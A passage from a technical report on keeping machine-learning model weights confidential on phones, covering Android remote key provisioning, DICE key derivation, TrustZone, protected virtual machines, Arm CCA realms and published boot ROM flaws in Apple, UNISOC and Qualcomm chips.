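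This prevents linking only if the two components do not combine their data. Direct anonymous attestation prevented linking mathematically, even if the issuer and the verifier cooperated. Google says that its server does not keep persistent signing records or build profiles of devices, and that independent auditors examine the service as a certificate authority. It also says that companies receiving attestations could link two keys only if the same app generated both within one 14-day period.

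### From a key in the TEE to a secret in the fuses

A certificate from Google is only as reliable as the device key behind it, and the location of that key depends on the phone. Google planned RKP in three phases:

| Phase | Where the root is | What the phone sends to Google |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a key pair held by the TEE | One certificate, which the TEE signs for itself |
| 2 | In a secret in the chip's fuses, which only the boot ROM can read | A chain of certificates, one for each boot stage |
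| 3 | As in phase 2 | The same chain, with the chip's designer also registering or certifying the device key |

In phase 1, the secure-world software can use the root key directly, so software that took control of the TEE could request new certificates. Phase 1 is better than a factory key because each phone has its own root key. However, the single certificate contains no measurement of what is running, so the provider still has to trust the secure world.

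Phase 2 moves the root below any software that the phone can update. Google also allows code that acts as an extension of the ROM to hold the root. Phase 3 adds a second company's record of which device keys are genuine, so a dishonest or careless phone maker cannot register false keys unnoticed.

Phases 2 and 3 use the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) specifies it for designers whose products lack access to a TPM. DICE mixes each measurement into the secret that the next boot stage receives, whereas a TPM keeps measurements in the registers of a separate chip.

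### How DICE derives one secret from another

DICE depends on a key derivation function, or KDF, which turns a secret and some other data into a new secret. Anyone with the same inputs gets the same output, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output to the original secret. The basic rule is:

next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of next image, configuration)

An image is the software for one boot stage. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes the process from the moment the phone starts:

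1. The boot ROM reads the unique device secret from the fuses and locks the fuses against further reading until the next restart.
2. It derives the device key pair from that secret.
3. It loads the next image, hashes it, and derives the next secret by the rule above.
4. It derives a key pair for the next stage from that new secret.
5. It uses the device's private key to sign a certificate that contains the next stage's public key, its hash and other details of the start-up.
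6. It destroys the device's private key and starts the next stage, passing on the new secret and the certificate.

The next stage does the same for the stage after it, using its own secret instead of the device secret. It must destroy or protect its secret before handing over control, because the design fails if a later stage can use an earlier stage's secret.

Google's *Open Profile for DICE* specifies the calculation more exactly:

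secret[n+1] = KDF(secret[n], H(code || configuration || authority || mode || hidden))

As in the TPM's extend rule, the stage joins the inputs and hashes them. The resulting secret is 32 bytes long. The five inputs are:

- code: the hash of the next image
- configuration: security settings and version information
- authority: a hash representing the public key or keys that secure boot accepts
- mode: normal, debug, recovery or not configured
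- hidden: an optional value that appears in no certificate, for example one that changes when the phone gets a new owner

The certificate for each stage includes all of these except the hidden value, so a verifier can see what went into the secret. Google's *Android Profile for DICE* adds that a phone's certificate may list the mode as normal only if secure boot and rollback protection are on, the phone accepts only the keys for production software, debugging is off, and the software came from its usual storage. The profile also defines an optional security version, a number that must rise with every update that changes the image's hash. A verifier can then require, for example, version 12 or later, without the list of every acceptable hash that IBM's measurement system required.

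### One changed image in three stages

Consider a simplified phone that loads three images after the boot ROM: a bootloader L, the secure-world operating system T2, and KeyMint, K. As in the earlier example, T2 replaces the vulnerable T1. S0 is the device secret in the fuses, and c1, c2 and c3 stand for the configuration and other inputs at each stage. The phone computes:

- S1 = KDF(S0, H(L), c1)
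- S2 = KDF(S1, H(T2), c2)
- S3 = KDF(S2, H(K), c3)

It also produces three certificates. The key derived from S0 signs the bootloader's certificate, the key from S1 signs the operating system's, and the key from S2 signs KeyMint's.

Now suppose the owner manages to put T1 back, and everything else stays the same:

| | With T2 | With T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader's secret | S1 | S1 |
| Bootloader's certificate | Contains H(L) | Identical |
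| Operating system's secret | S2 = KDF(S1, H(T2), c2) | S2\* = KDF(S1, H(T1), c2) |
| Operating system's certificate | Contains H(T2) | Contains H(T1) and a different public key |
| KeyMint's secret | S3 = KDF(S2, H(K), c3) | S3\* = KDF(S2\*, H(K), c3) |
| KeyMint's certificate | Signed with the key from S2 | Signed with the key from S2\* |

KeyMint's keys have changed even though KeyMint is the same. A verifier that knows the device's public key checks the three signatures in order, finds H(T1) in the second certificate, and rejects the phone. Android's key attestation could contain identical boot fields for T1 and T2, but the DICE chain distinguishes them and so gives a model provider the missing measurement of the secure world.

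T1 cannot hide its identity by putting its own public key in T2's certificate, because it would need the bootloader's private key to sign the altered certificate. That key is derived from S1, which the bootloader destroyed or locked away before T1 started. Without S1, T1 also cannot compute S2, which it would need to sign as T2.

A malicious bootloader could sign false claims about later boot stages, because it would have a secret to sign them with. But the boot ROM would have hashed the bootloader first, so the bootloader's own certificate would show that it was not the genuine one.

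The design also lets a phone recover from a copied secret through a software update, whereas a copied factory key remains just as useful after the update. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in T2 while the phone is running and copies S2. The attacker can now sign as T2, and the chain will show nothing wrong, because T2 was intact when the bootloader measured it. When the maker releases T3, the phone derives a new secret, KDF(S1, H(T3), c2). This depends on S1 and not on S2, so the copied secret does not help the attacker sign as T3. A verifier that accepts only T3 or later can trust the phone again, unless the attacker also finds a flaw in T3.

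This scheme depends on the security of the boot ROM. The Android Open Source Project says that a phone can be patched and verified remotely "as long as the ROM isn't compromised". That condition can fail, since researchers have found flaws in boot ROMs. Anyone who obtained S0 could compute every later secret for whatever software they chose to name, and produce a chain that verifies as genuine. No update could fix this, because the maker can't replace the ROM or the secret.

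Some chips also lack the hardware for the full design. Google's profile lets makers run DICE in early firmware instead, using a secret that the firmware can then block later code from reading. Measurement starts later in the boot sequence, so changes to that firmware or to anything that runs before it do not affect the derived secrets, and the verifier has to trust all of that code.

### A second secret for sealing

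These secrets change at every update, which is a problem for a provider that wants a customer's phone to store the model key between sessions. A model key sealed to S2 would become unreadable once T3 arrived, as with data sealed to TPM registers.

Google's profile therefore defines an optional second secret that leaves out the code and configuration:

sealing secret[n+1] = KDF(sealing secret[n], H(authority || mode || hidden))

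This stays the same when the maker updates its software with the same signing authority. It changes if the phone starts in debug mode, so data sealed in normal mode can't be read there.

However, because T1, T2 and T3 all get the same sealing secret, an owner who could return to T1 and exploit its vulnerability could unseal a model key that the provider had released to T2. The profile therefore says that sealing works well only alongside some form of verified boot. It also describes a stronger option for chips with extra hardware, in which each release can derive sealing keys for its own version and earlier ones but not for later ones. T3 could then open a model key sealed under T2 and reseal it under its own version, and neither T1 nor T2 could open the new copy.

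### The chain stops at Google

In step 5 of provisioning, the phone sends its DICE chain to Google's server, which checks it and issues certificates in the standard format that Android attestation already used. Google describes the service as a "format translator". An ordinary app's server receives only these certificates, not the DICE chain.

Google passes on little extra information. According to the Android Open Source Project's August 2026 description, the provisioning part of the certificate has two fields. One is the count of recently issued certificates. The other, validated_attested_entity, shows that the chip's manufacturer directly vouched for the key's origin, and whether the key is in the TEE or in a StrongBox chip. Neither field contains a hash or version of the secure-world operating system. A July 2025 copy of the project's page listed only the count.

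Google withholds the chain because the device's public key is a permanent identifier. An app that could read the chain could recognise the phone after a factory reset and share that identity with other apps. The Android Open Source Project requires that public APIs never expose the device secret or anything derived from it. Earlier rules also required KeyMint to encrypt the chain so that only an approved server could read it.

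A model provider is therefore only slightly better informed than before. It knows that Google recently agreed to certify the phone's keys and, if the phone is in phase 2 or 3, that Google had a measurement of the secure world when it did so. The provider cannot see that measurement or set a minimum version, so a provider that wanted T3 would have to accept T2 if Google was willing to certify it. Samsung's customers depended on Samsung's verdict in the same way.

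Even Google has no such chain for phase 1 phones. The validated_attested_entity field helps a little because it records the chip maker's involvement, but an app's server has no field that shows the phase directly.

A phone maker might be able to offer more. The secure hardware is not tied to Google's address, and it is rkpd, on the Android side, that decides where to send requests. A maker that ran its own provisioning server could read the chains of its own phones and tell a partner which secure-world version each one had. The provider would also still need evidence about its own trusted application, because RKP on an ordinary phone certifies KeyMint's keys. (RKP can also certify keys for certain virtual machines, which offer another place to run a model.)

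### The new root certificate in 2026

Google's statements conflict on when RKP became compulsory. Bires wrote that Android 13 would require it, and the Android Open Source Project still gave that version in July 2025 but had changed it to Android 15 by August 2026. According to Android Developers, support is optional under Android 15, and phones launching with Android 16 support only RKP. The Android 16 launch cutoff is the useful one for a provider, because other phones that support RKP may also have a factory key, including those that launched earlier and were updated to Android 16.

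A change of root certificate in 2026 made the two kinds of key easier to tell apart. The old Google root uses an RSA key. The new one uses ECDSA, a signature method with shorter keys, on the P-384 curve. The changeover went as follows:

- By January 2026, developers were supposed to add the new root to the list their servers trusted.
- On 1 February, the new root began signing certificate chains for phones that use RKP.
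- By 10 April, those phones were to use the new root exclusively.
- Phones with factory keys stayed on the old root, because they cannot rotate their keys.

Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms that the April change took effect. Servers now need both the new root, to accept most modern Android phones, and the old root, to accept phones with factory keys. Google did not change the attestation format, but it plans to add a key for ML-DSA, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. It advises developers not to have their servers download the list of trusted roots at runtime, since anyone who could tamper with the download could add their own root.

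Most services will want to accept both roots, but a model provider may not. A-SIT Plus considers it reasonable for services with higher security needs to prefer or require RKP. Since factory-keyed phones remain on the old root, a provider can require RKP by releasing the model key only to phones whose chain ends at the new root. A leaked batch key would then be useless against the provider's server, even before Google revoked it. However, this would exclude every customer with an older phone, including the many whose makers never mishandled a key.

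## Running the decrypted model in TrustZone, virtual machines and realms, 2024 to 2026

After a phone passes attestation and receives the model key, it still has to run the decrypted model in memory that Android cannot read. This was easy for the 49-kilobyte model used to test Offline Model Guard. Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, takes about 8 gigabytes even at one byte per weight. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary smartphones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory, which Android and its apps also need.

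### Memory, accelerators and drivers

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the secure world typically has 10 to 32 megabytes of memory. Phone makers usually set this amount at start-up and keep it small because Android cannot use the reserved memory, even when no model is running. Adding more later is difficult because TrustZone's memory controller can protect only eight regions, and each must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. Once a phone has been running for a while, Android's data is scattered across memory, so Android has to move some of it to clear a large stretch.

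The secure world also lacks an accelerator. Many phone chips include a neural processing unit, or NPU, which multiplies matrices much faster than the main processor. Photo and camera apps use it, so makers assign it to the normal world. On Wang and colleagues' development board, Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) without the NPU. Using the NPU made this stage 12.5 times faster.

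Moving the NPU into the secure world would require a driver for it there. Secure-world operating systems differ from vendor to vendor, and chip makers write their NPU drivers, which are often closed-source, for mainstream systems such as Linux. Wang and colleagues, whose entire secure-world operating system had 17,000 lines of code, estimated that one such driver and the parts of Linux it depends on came to more than 60,000.

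Some researchers avoided these limits by running most of the model outside the TEE. The simplest versions left the layers outside unprotected, while others disguised the weights first, but later work recovered information from several of the disguises. *Amulet* is a recent attempt to do this safely. After attestation, the TEE decrypts the model, scrambles all of its weights with secret random matrices, and passes the scrambled model to the ordinary graphics processor. Only the user's input and the final result then need to pass through the TEE. The paper includes a proof that the scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals, but the model takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected one. The designs below keep all the decrypted weights inside a protected area that is meant to be large and fast enough to run the model.

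### TZ-LLM borrows memory from Android

Wang and colleagues kept TrustZone but changed how a trusted application gets its memory. Their prototype runs llama.cpp, a program for running language models, as a trusted application on OpenHarmony, an open-source mobile operating system.

The phone's ordinary storage holds the encrypted model and the model key, which is encrypted under another key that the hardware protects. Only the secure-world operating system can decrypt the model key, and it lets only the language-model application use it. The provider has to trust that operating system, the secure monitor, the application, a small NPU driver and the hardware, but not Android or the other trusted applications.

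TZ-LLM has no remote attestation. It relies on secure boot to ensure that the trusted software is genuine, and it starts with the encrypted model key already on the phone. A provider that wanted evidence before sending the key would have to add the sequence for releasing it. On an ordinary Android phone, the provider would still have no evidence about the secure-world version or the trusted application, because Android key attestation reports neither.

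Wang and colleagues first measured a simple version that borrows memory when the user makes a request and returns it afterwards. For Llama-3-8B, the preparation added 11.6 seconds before the model could start on the prompt:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the program and read the model's description | 2.3 seconds |
| Clear 8 gigabytes of unbroken memory | up to 4.2 seconds |
| Read the encrypted weights from storage | about 4.2 seconds |
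| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 seconds |

The reading time is the total minus the other three steps, and is consistent with the board's storage speed of about 2 gigabytes a second. Decryption is the shortest step, so encrypting the model adds much less time than finding room for it in memory.

A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the application always knows which weights it will need next. TZ-LLM therefore starts running the model while it is still loading. It handles each group of weights as follows:

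1. The secure world asks Android for more memory next to the region it already holds, and checks that the new memory really is adjacent.
2. Android reads the encrypted weights from storage into the new memory. Android can still access this memory, but the weights are unreadable without the model key.
3. The secure world extends its protected region to cover the new memory, which shuts Android out.
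4. The trusted application checks that Android supplied the right data and decrypts it.
5. The processor or the NPU uses the weights.

While the NPU runs one layer, the processor can decrypt the next and the storage can read the one after that. When several tasks need the processor, TZ-LLM prioritizes the one delaying the earliest unfinished layer.

After the reply, the application releases memory from the last layer towards the first, which keeps the region contiguous. If Android is not short of memory, it keeps some of the early layers decrypted so that the next reply can start at once while the later layers load. TZ-LLM also saves a snapshot of the program just after it starts, which avoids most of the 2.3-second first step.

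TZ-LLM's method is less efficient for models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as mixture-of-experts models. TZ-LLM can't predict which weights such a model will need, so it loads them all.

### Sharing the neural processor

TZ-LLM leaves the full NPU driver in the normal world, where it manages power and decides whose job runs next. The secure world gets a second driver of only about 1,000 lines, which starts the model's own jobs. For each of those jobs, the secure world puts an empty placeholder in the normal driver's queue. When the placeholder's turn comes, the secure world takes over the NPU:

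1. It blocks Android from the NPU's controls.
2. It waits for any job that Android has already started to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to the protected memory and starts the model's job.

If step 3 came first, one of Android's own jobs could be running while the NPU had access to the weights. The secure world also numbers its jobs, so Android cannot repeat or reorder them. Android can delay them, but that only slows the reply.

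Switching the NPU between two complete drivers would take 32 milliseconds each time, because the new driver has to set up the device again. With the shared arrangement, when the language model and another app used the NPU at the same time, each ran at most 4% slower than if both had used it from the normal world.

### What TZ-LLM costs

Wang and colleagues tested four models, with 1.1 billion to 8 billion weights, on a development board with 16 gigabytes of memory. They measured the time to the first token of a reply and the speed of decoding, the stage that generates the remaining tokens.

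| TZ-LLM compared with | Wait for the first token | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| The simple TrustZone version, without the NPU | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model loaded from storage | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

The second row is the fairest measure of the overhead of protection if the unprotected app would also load its model for each request. Compared with an app that kept the whole model in memory, TZ-LLM had an overhead of 8.1% to 21.2% on two benchmarks with longer prompts, but 2.5 to 3.7 times on short chat messages, where loading takes up most of the wait. Wang and colleagues consider it impractical to keep a large model in a phone's memory all the time. That is more convincing for the 8-gigabyte model than for the smallest one, which takes up 1 gigabyte.

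Other apps also slow down while Android clears memory. Scores on Geekbench, a standard speed test, fell by up to 6.7% while the model was processing a prompt.

### ASGARD puts the model in a virtual machine

TZ-LLM still needs the phone maker to allow a large trusted application and the driver code for each chip's NPU into the secure world. ASGARD leaves the secure world unchanged and runs the model in a virtual machine, a separate operating system that shares the phone's hardware with Android.

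Software called a hypervisor runs beneath Android and the virtual machine and controls which memory each can reach. Moon and colleagues built on pKVM, a hypervisor for Android phones with two parts. The larger part belongs to Android's kernel and allocates memory and processor time to each system. The smaller part, which Android cannot control, enforces the limits on memory access. Android can take memory back from the virtual machine, but the smaller part erases it first. As with TrustZone, Android can stop the model from running but cannot read it.

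The virtual machine runs Linux, so the chip maker's own NPU driver works there without changes. The provider sends the model as follows:

1. The phone starts through its normal secure boot, which checks the hypervisor.
2. The virtual machine starts only if it belongs to a genuine phone, the phone is locked, and the provider has signed the virtual machine's software.
3. The phone gives the virtual machine an attestation key and a sealing key. The sealing key stays the same each time that virtual machine starts.
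4. The first time, the provider uses the attestation key to authenticate the virtual machine, then sends it the model over an encrypted connection.
5. Before shutting down, the virtual machine encrypts the model with the sealing key and saves it in ordinary storage. It reads the model from there the next time.

A customer therefore needs a connection only for the first start, whereas Offline Model Guard requires one for every start. But the provider cannot refuse a customer at later starts.

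The phone has to be locked because the hypervisor comes in the same file as Android's kernel, so an owner who could install a different kernel could also replace the hypervisor. A provider that runs its model in the secure world can, in principle, accept customers with unusual versions of Android, but a provider that uses ASGARD cannot.

ASGARD also requires the provider to trust more software. On the chips it targets, privileged secure-world software can read all normal-world memory, including the hypervisor's, so the secure world stays in the trusted computing base. ASGARD adds the hypervisor and the virtual machine's software to that base. Moon and colleagues cut the virtual machine's software from 28.0 to 17.4 megabytes by removing everything the model did not need. They compare this with 1.5 megabytes for the secure-world operating system of Google's Pixel XL and 0.21 megabytes for that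 of Samsung's Galaxy S7. The smaller part of the hypervisor grew from about 12,000 lines to a little over 14,000, mostly to control which memory the NPU can read. ASGARD also resets the NPU whenever control of it changes, so that Android cannot read weights left in it.

### What ASGARD costs

On a development board, MobileNetV1, a small image-recognition model, ran 2.01% slower with ASGARD than without protection. This figure excludes the time spent passing data between the app and the virtual machine. A simulated version of ShadowNet, which disguises the model's weights, took more than four times as long as ASGARD.

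The slowdown depends on how often the NPU has to interrupt the virtual machine. Each time the NPU reaches an operation it does not support, it hands the work to the main processor through Android, which takes time. A small text-generation model made 38 of these handoffs and ran 33.88% slower. Moon and colleagues reordered the model's operations to group the unsupported ones where possible, which cut the handoffs to 20 and the slowdown to 3.26%. Across six models, the reordered versions ranged from 1.36% faster to 6.07% slower than the unprotected ones. The speedup presumably came from the new order, which the unprotected versions did not use.

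These were all small models, and each virtual machine had 512 megabytes of memory, so the results do not show how ASGARD would handle an 8-gigabyte language model. ASGARD would also need more work to run on some phones. On Google's Pixel 6, for example, only the secure world can reset the NPU, so the hypervisor would need extra code to request each reset.

### Android's attestation for virtual machines

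Android's version of this idea is the protected virtual machine (pVM). According to Android's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware*, a pVM's memory stays inaccessible even if an attacker has compromised Android, and chip and phone makers can supply their own kinds of pVM.

Android sets up each pVM and might tamper with the set-up, so a small program called pvmfw, which Android cannot skip, runs first inside every pVM. According to Android's code notes, pvmfw checks the set-up, derives the pVM's secrets using DICE, and stops the pVM from starting if any check fails.

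Android's *pVM DICE Chain* divides the work of building the DICE certificate chain between the phone's vendor and the pVM:

| Part of the chain | Who produces it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| From the boot ROM to the software that loads pvmfw | The vendor | Each early boot stage |
| The vendor's last certificate | The vendor | pvmfw, the hypervisor and any other code that pvmfw's security depends on |
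| The remaining certificates | pvmfw and the pVM's operating system | The software inside the pVM |

The last certificate in the chain lists all the app packages and system modules the pVM has loaded. Android's *VM Remote Attestation* copies this list into a field called vmComponents. For the speech-recognition provider, this fills the largest gap in Android key attestation, which does not identify the protected program that will receive the model. The provider could put its transcription program in a pVM and release the model key only if vmComponents listed that program and nothing unexpected.

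The vendor's part of the chain is less exact because the requirement names pvmfw and the hypervisor but lets the vendor decide which other code to include. On a chip whose secure world can read all memory, a careful vendor would include the secure-world operating system.

A certificate chain can also be consistent and still start from a key that somebody made up. Android's standard test for phone makers checks the format of the certificates and whether each one verifies the next. Remote attestation checks that the chain really starts in the boot ROM, which requires the maker to have registered the phone's root public key for Remote Key Provisioning while the phone was in the factory.

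OmniROM's *VM Remote Attestation*, a copy of Android's attestation document, gives machine-learning models as an example of software that needs this protection. It says a pVM can prove that nobody has tampered with its components and that it is running on a device the provisioning service trusts. Google normally runs that service, so the model provider can check its own program but still depends on Google's judgement of the phone.

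Android has strongly recommended the feature since Android 15 but does not require it, so a provider also has to find out which of its customers' phones support it. Speed may be another problem. When Moon and colleagues wrote, Android's virtual machines had protected access only to the main processor, so ASGARD had to add protected access to the NPU.

### Realms remove the secure world from the trusted software

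TZ-LLM, ASGARD and Offline Model Guard all fail if an attacker takes over the secure-world operating system. Arm's newer processor design, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), avoids this dependence. It adds two worlds to TrustZone's normal and secure worlds. The realm world runs protected virtual machines, called realms. The root world contains only the secure monitor.

The hardware checks every memory access against these rules:

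| Software running in | Can access the memory of |
|---|---|
| The normal world | The normal world |
| The secure world | The secure and normal worlds |
| The realm world | The realm and normal worlds |
| The root world | All four worlds |

The secure world and the realm world therefore cannot read each other. If a bad trusted application took over the secure-world operating system, a model in a realm would still be safe.

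An ordinary hypervisor in the normal world allocates memory and processor time to each realm but cannot read the realm's contents. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a program in the realm world, carries out the hypervisor's requests and isolates realms from one another. The provider has to trust the hardware, the secure monitor, the RMM and the software inside its own realm. Abdollahi and colleagues consider the secure monitor and the RMM trustworthy because both are small and researchers have formally verified the RMM.

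CCA also removes some practical obstacles. Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024) point out in *GUARANTEE* that a realm can use as much memory as the phone has free, and that the hypervisor can reclaim it when the realm ends. They also expect developers to be able to run realms without a business relationship with the phone's vendor, which trusted applications usually require.

### What a realm reports

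A realm's attestation has two parts. The platform token describes the phone's hardware and firmware, and the realm token describes the realm itself.

Trusted Firmware-A's *Runtime Security Engine (RSE)* describes where the platform token comes from in Arm's reference design. The security engine, a separate processor on the same chip, starts first from its own boot ROM and checks the first software that the main processor will run. As the rest of the firmware loads, the engine stores measurements of it in memory that other processors cannot reach, using the same extend rule as a TPM.

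A sample platform token lists 13 pieces of firmware and configuration data, including the early boot stages, the secure monitor and the RMM. For each, it gives a hash and identifies the signing key. A provider that received this token could reject a phone with an outdated monitor, which it cannot do with Android key attestation. The sample has no entry for a secure-world operating system, but the provider does not need to check that system because it cannot read a realm's memory.

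The realm token contains the measurement the RMM made while loading the realm, and any it added later. The RMM signs this token with a realm attestation key, which it gets from the security engine. The request for the platform token includes a hash of that key's public half. This binds the two tokens, so nobody can combine a good platform token from one phone with a realm token from another.

### Delivering a model to a realm

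Siby and colleagues designed GuaranTEE, a delivery sequence built around these tokens. A third party that the user and the provider both trust publishes the realm's software, so each can find out what will run.

1. An app downloads the realm's software and asks the hypervisor to create a realm.
2. The RMM copies the software into protected memory and measures it. Once the realm is active, the hypervisor can't add anything to it.
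3. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the provider and sends both tokens.
4. The provider checks the tokens and sends the model.
5. The app puts inputs in a folder that it shares with the realm, and the realm puts its results there.

The realm's software can also enforce a licence, for example by shutting down after a certain date or number of requests. Offline Model Guard could check a licence only when the enclave started. The provider's measurement of the realm includes the program that counts requests, so the customer cannot change that program without changing the measurement.

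### Overheads measured in a simulator

The two studies of models in realms both used Arm's simulator because no CCA hardware was available. The simulator correctly counts the instructions a program executes but does not predict how long they would take on a real chip. It also lacked the component that produces platform tokens, so Siby and colleagues could not test the attestation step of their design.

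A 16-megabyte image-recognition model needed 1.62 times as many instructions per image in a realm as in an ordinary virtual machine. Creating the realm took 26.6 times as many instructions as creating the virtual machine when the software image was 98 megabytes, and 37.5 times as many when it was 139 megabytes. The researchers therefore advised developers to leave out anything the model does not need. A provider that starts a realm once a day could accept the startup overhead more easily than one that starts a realm for every request.

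A year later, Abdollahi and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, tested eight models, the largest a language model with 1.1 billion weights. Running them in realms took only 17% to 22% more instructions. Most of the extra work comes from interruptions, which the RMM has to handle before passing them to the hypervisor.

The overhead of running the same image-recognition model in a realm was 62% in the first study and about 21% in the second, but part of that difference may come from the measurement methods. The first study measured all of the simulator's activity and subtracted an estimate of its idle activity, and its results for the ordinary virtual machine varied widely between runs. The second traced a processor core's instructions directly. Its figures are the better estimates, though Abdollahi and colleagues caution that they are only a first approximation.

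Neither study used an accelerator. Abdollahi and colleagues list NPU and graphics support among Arm's planned improvements to CCA. Until realms have this support, a large language model would run on the main processor. In the TZ-LLM experiment, the main processor took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt, so the missing NPU would matter much more than a 20% overhead.

### Whether phones have the hardware

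Wang and colleagues wrote that mobile devices did not yet have hardware for confidential virtual machines, the category that includes realms. They posted their paper in November 2025 and presented it in April 2026. *DICE-anchored Realms on Arm CCA* (Ferro, Sisinni and colleagues, April 2026) still described hardware support as emerging. Neither paper rules out the release of a phone with this hardware later in 2026, but a provider could not count on customers already having one.

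Android's definition of a pVM covers virtual machines in either the normal world or the realm world, so a provider could develop one for current phones and perhaps move it to realms later.

### Keys that depend on the realm's software

A CCA token describes a realm at one moment, but standard CCA does not give the realm keys that depend on its software. A provider that wants to recognise the same realm later has to ask for another token. Ferro and colleagues propose using DICE to derive such keys, with one step for each layer:

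- monitor's secret = F(device secret || monitor's measurement)
- RMM's secret = F(monitor's secret || RMM's measurement)
- realm's secret = F(RMM's secret || realm's measurement)

F is a one-way function. The realm's measurement covers its software, its settings and a value that distinguishes it from other realms running the same program. As in any DICE chain, changing any of these gives the realm different keys.

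The RMM keeps the realm's secret and derives two key pairs from it, one for signing attestation tokens and one for identifying the realm when it connects to a server. The realm can request signatures made with these keys but cannot access the private keys. After checking a realm's full attestation once, a provider could recognise the unchanged realm by its identity key instead of checking a new token for every connection.

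As in other DICE chains, updating the RMM makes a model sealed with the old keys unreadable. Ferro and colleagues leave this problem for future work. They want a new version to recover data from older ones without letting an attacker return to an old version with known flaws. Google's DICE profile for Android already describes a similar scheme for chips with extra hardware.

They sketch an example in which a language model's weights and private instructions stay in a realm while the ordinary operating system handles the network and user interface. They argue that the security is worth a slight delay, but they have not built or timed the system.

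### Attacks outside the designs' scope

Physical attack is the most important omission for a model provider, because the adversary may own the phone and can open it. TrustZone does not encrypt the phone's memory, so Wang and colleagues leave attacks on the memory chips to future hardware. Moon and colleagues defend only against software attacks. Both studies of models in realms trust the hardware, and Ferro and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot probe the wiring inside the chip.

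Realms should still protect weights better than the other designs against a customer who reads the phone's memory chips, because CCA hardware encrypts the weights in realm memory. Such a customer might get readable weights from a phone running TZ-LLM or ASGARD. TZ-LLM adds to this risk when it keeps decrypted layers in memory between requests.

The threat models of all these designs also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. In TZ-LLM, Android can see how much memory each group of weights needs and how long each NPU job takes. In ASGARD, it can see when the NPU interrupts the model. This information may reveal the model's architecture, which some providers also want to keep secret. Wang and colleagues knew of no public case of someone stealing a language model's weights from a user's device through a side channel. Moon and colleagues note that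 attacks that recover weights usually need physical access. That requirement helps against malware, but less against a provider's customers, who all have physical access to their phones.

A customer can still learn about a model from its answers when the weights are hidden. Abdollahi and colleagues tested how well an attacker could tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Moving the model into a realm lowered the attacker's success rate by 12.4 percentage points on average for one model, but by only 4.2 for another. ASGARD returns answers without confidence scores, which gives such an attacker less information.

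TZ-LLM, ASGARD and GuaranTEE protect the user's data less than the weights, because inputs reach the model through the normal world. Malware that controlled Android could therefore listen to a user's recordings but not copy the speech-recognition model. Offline Model Guard avoided this by reading the microphone through the secure world. Siby and colleagues suggest connecting devices such as microphones directly to realms, which would require further changes to CCA.

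Every design depends on the phone's early boot stages. TZ-LLM and ASGARD rely on secure boot to load the right software, and the DICE proposal assumes that the boot ROM protects the device secret and measures the next stage correctly. An attacker who compromised the first stage could replace the secure-world operating system, the hypervisor or the RMM before it could protect the model.

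## Boot flaws in phones already sold, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, researchers have published boot flaws in phone chips from Apple, UNISOC, Qualcomm and MediaTek. A model provider needs to know whether the maker can repair phones it has already sold, and whether a compromised phone could still pass attestation.

### Apple's boot ROM

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published an exploit for the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips. Apple used these chips in iPhones from the 4S to the X, and MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of vulnerable devices in the hundreds of millions. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, a memory-handling error lets an attacker run their own code as the device starts. Apple cannot patch the flaw because it is in the boot ROM.

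Apple described the flaw's limits in *CVE-2019-8900*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An attacker needs physical access to the phone, and a restart undoes any changes. Without the owner's passcode or fingerprint, the attacker cannot reach information that the Secure Enclave protects.

These limits are reassuring for someone who has lost a phone, but they do little for a model provider, because the provider's customer knows the passcode and can copy the weights before restarting. The Secure Enclave does not protect the weights either, because outside developers have to decrypt them in an ordinary app.

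App Attest might not detect such a phone. Apple says the Secure Enclave keeps protecting its contents, which include the App Attest key, so the key could still sign requests after iOS is compromised. Apple also warns that App Attest cannot definitively identify a compromised operating system.

In June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift disclosed another unpatchable boot ROM flaw, in Apple's A12 and A13 chips. ChannelNews' *Older Apple Devices Hit By ‘Unpatchable’ Security Flaw* lists the iPhone XR, XS and 11 models, some iPads and three Apple Watch models as affected. PhoneArena's *Two more legacy iPhone processors are affected* adds the second-generation iPhone SE. Every generation of iPhone chip from the A5 to the A13 now has a published boot ROM flaw.

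### UNISOC's and Qualcomm's boot ROMs

UNISOC makes processors for cheap Android phones, including some sold by Samsung, Motorola and Nokia. The security company NCC Group tested three UNISOC chips, the Tiger T618, Tiger T700 and Tangula T740, and found several boot ROM flaws that could undermine secure boot (Zhuravlev, 2022, *There's Another Hole In Your SoC*). An attacker needed either brief physical access to the phone or malware that had already gained high privileges on it. UNISOC could not fix the flaws in chips it had already sold, but software updates could make it harder for malware to use the flaws to stay on a phone.

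NCC Group sent UNISOC its report on 2 June 2022. UNISOC asked for an eight-week delay before publication, did not answer three requests for an update in July, and then asked for an extension to 2 September. Four days before that date, it asked for up to three more months, but NCC Group published on 2 September.

Qualcomm's case, CVE-2026-25262, took longer to become public. The security company Kaspersky reported the flaw in March 2025, and Qualcomm acknowledged it the next month, according to Kaspersky (2026). Kaspersky ICS CERT published its advisory, *KLCERT-25-012* (2026), in April 2026. The advisory lists seven chip series: MDM9x07, MDM9x45, MDM9x65, MSM8909, MSM8916, MSM8952 and SDX50. An attacker with physical access could write data where the boot ROM should not allow it, bypass secure boot and run code with the highest privileges. The advisory rates the attack's complexity as high,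 although Kaspersky says an attacker needs only a few minutes with the device. Kaspersky also warns that other Qualcomm chips may have the flaw.

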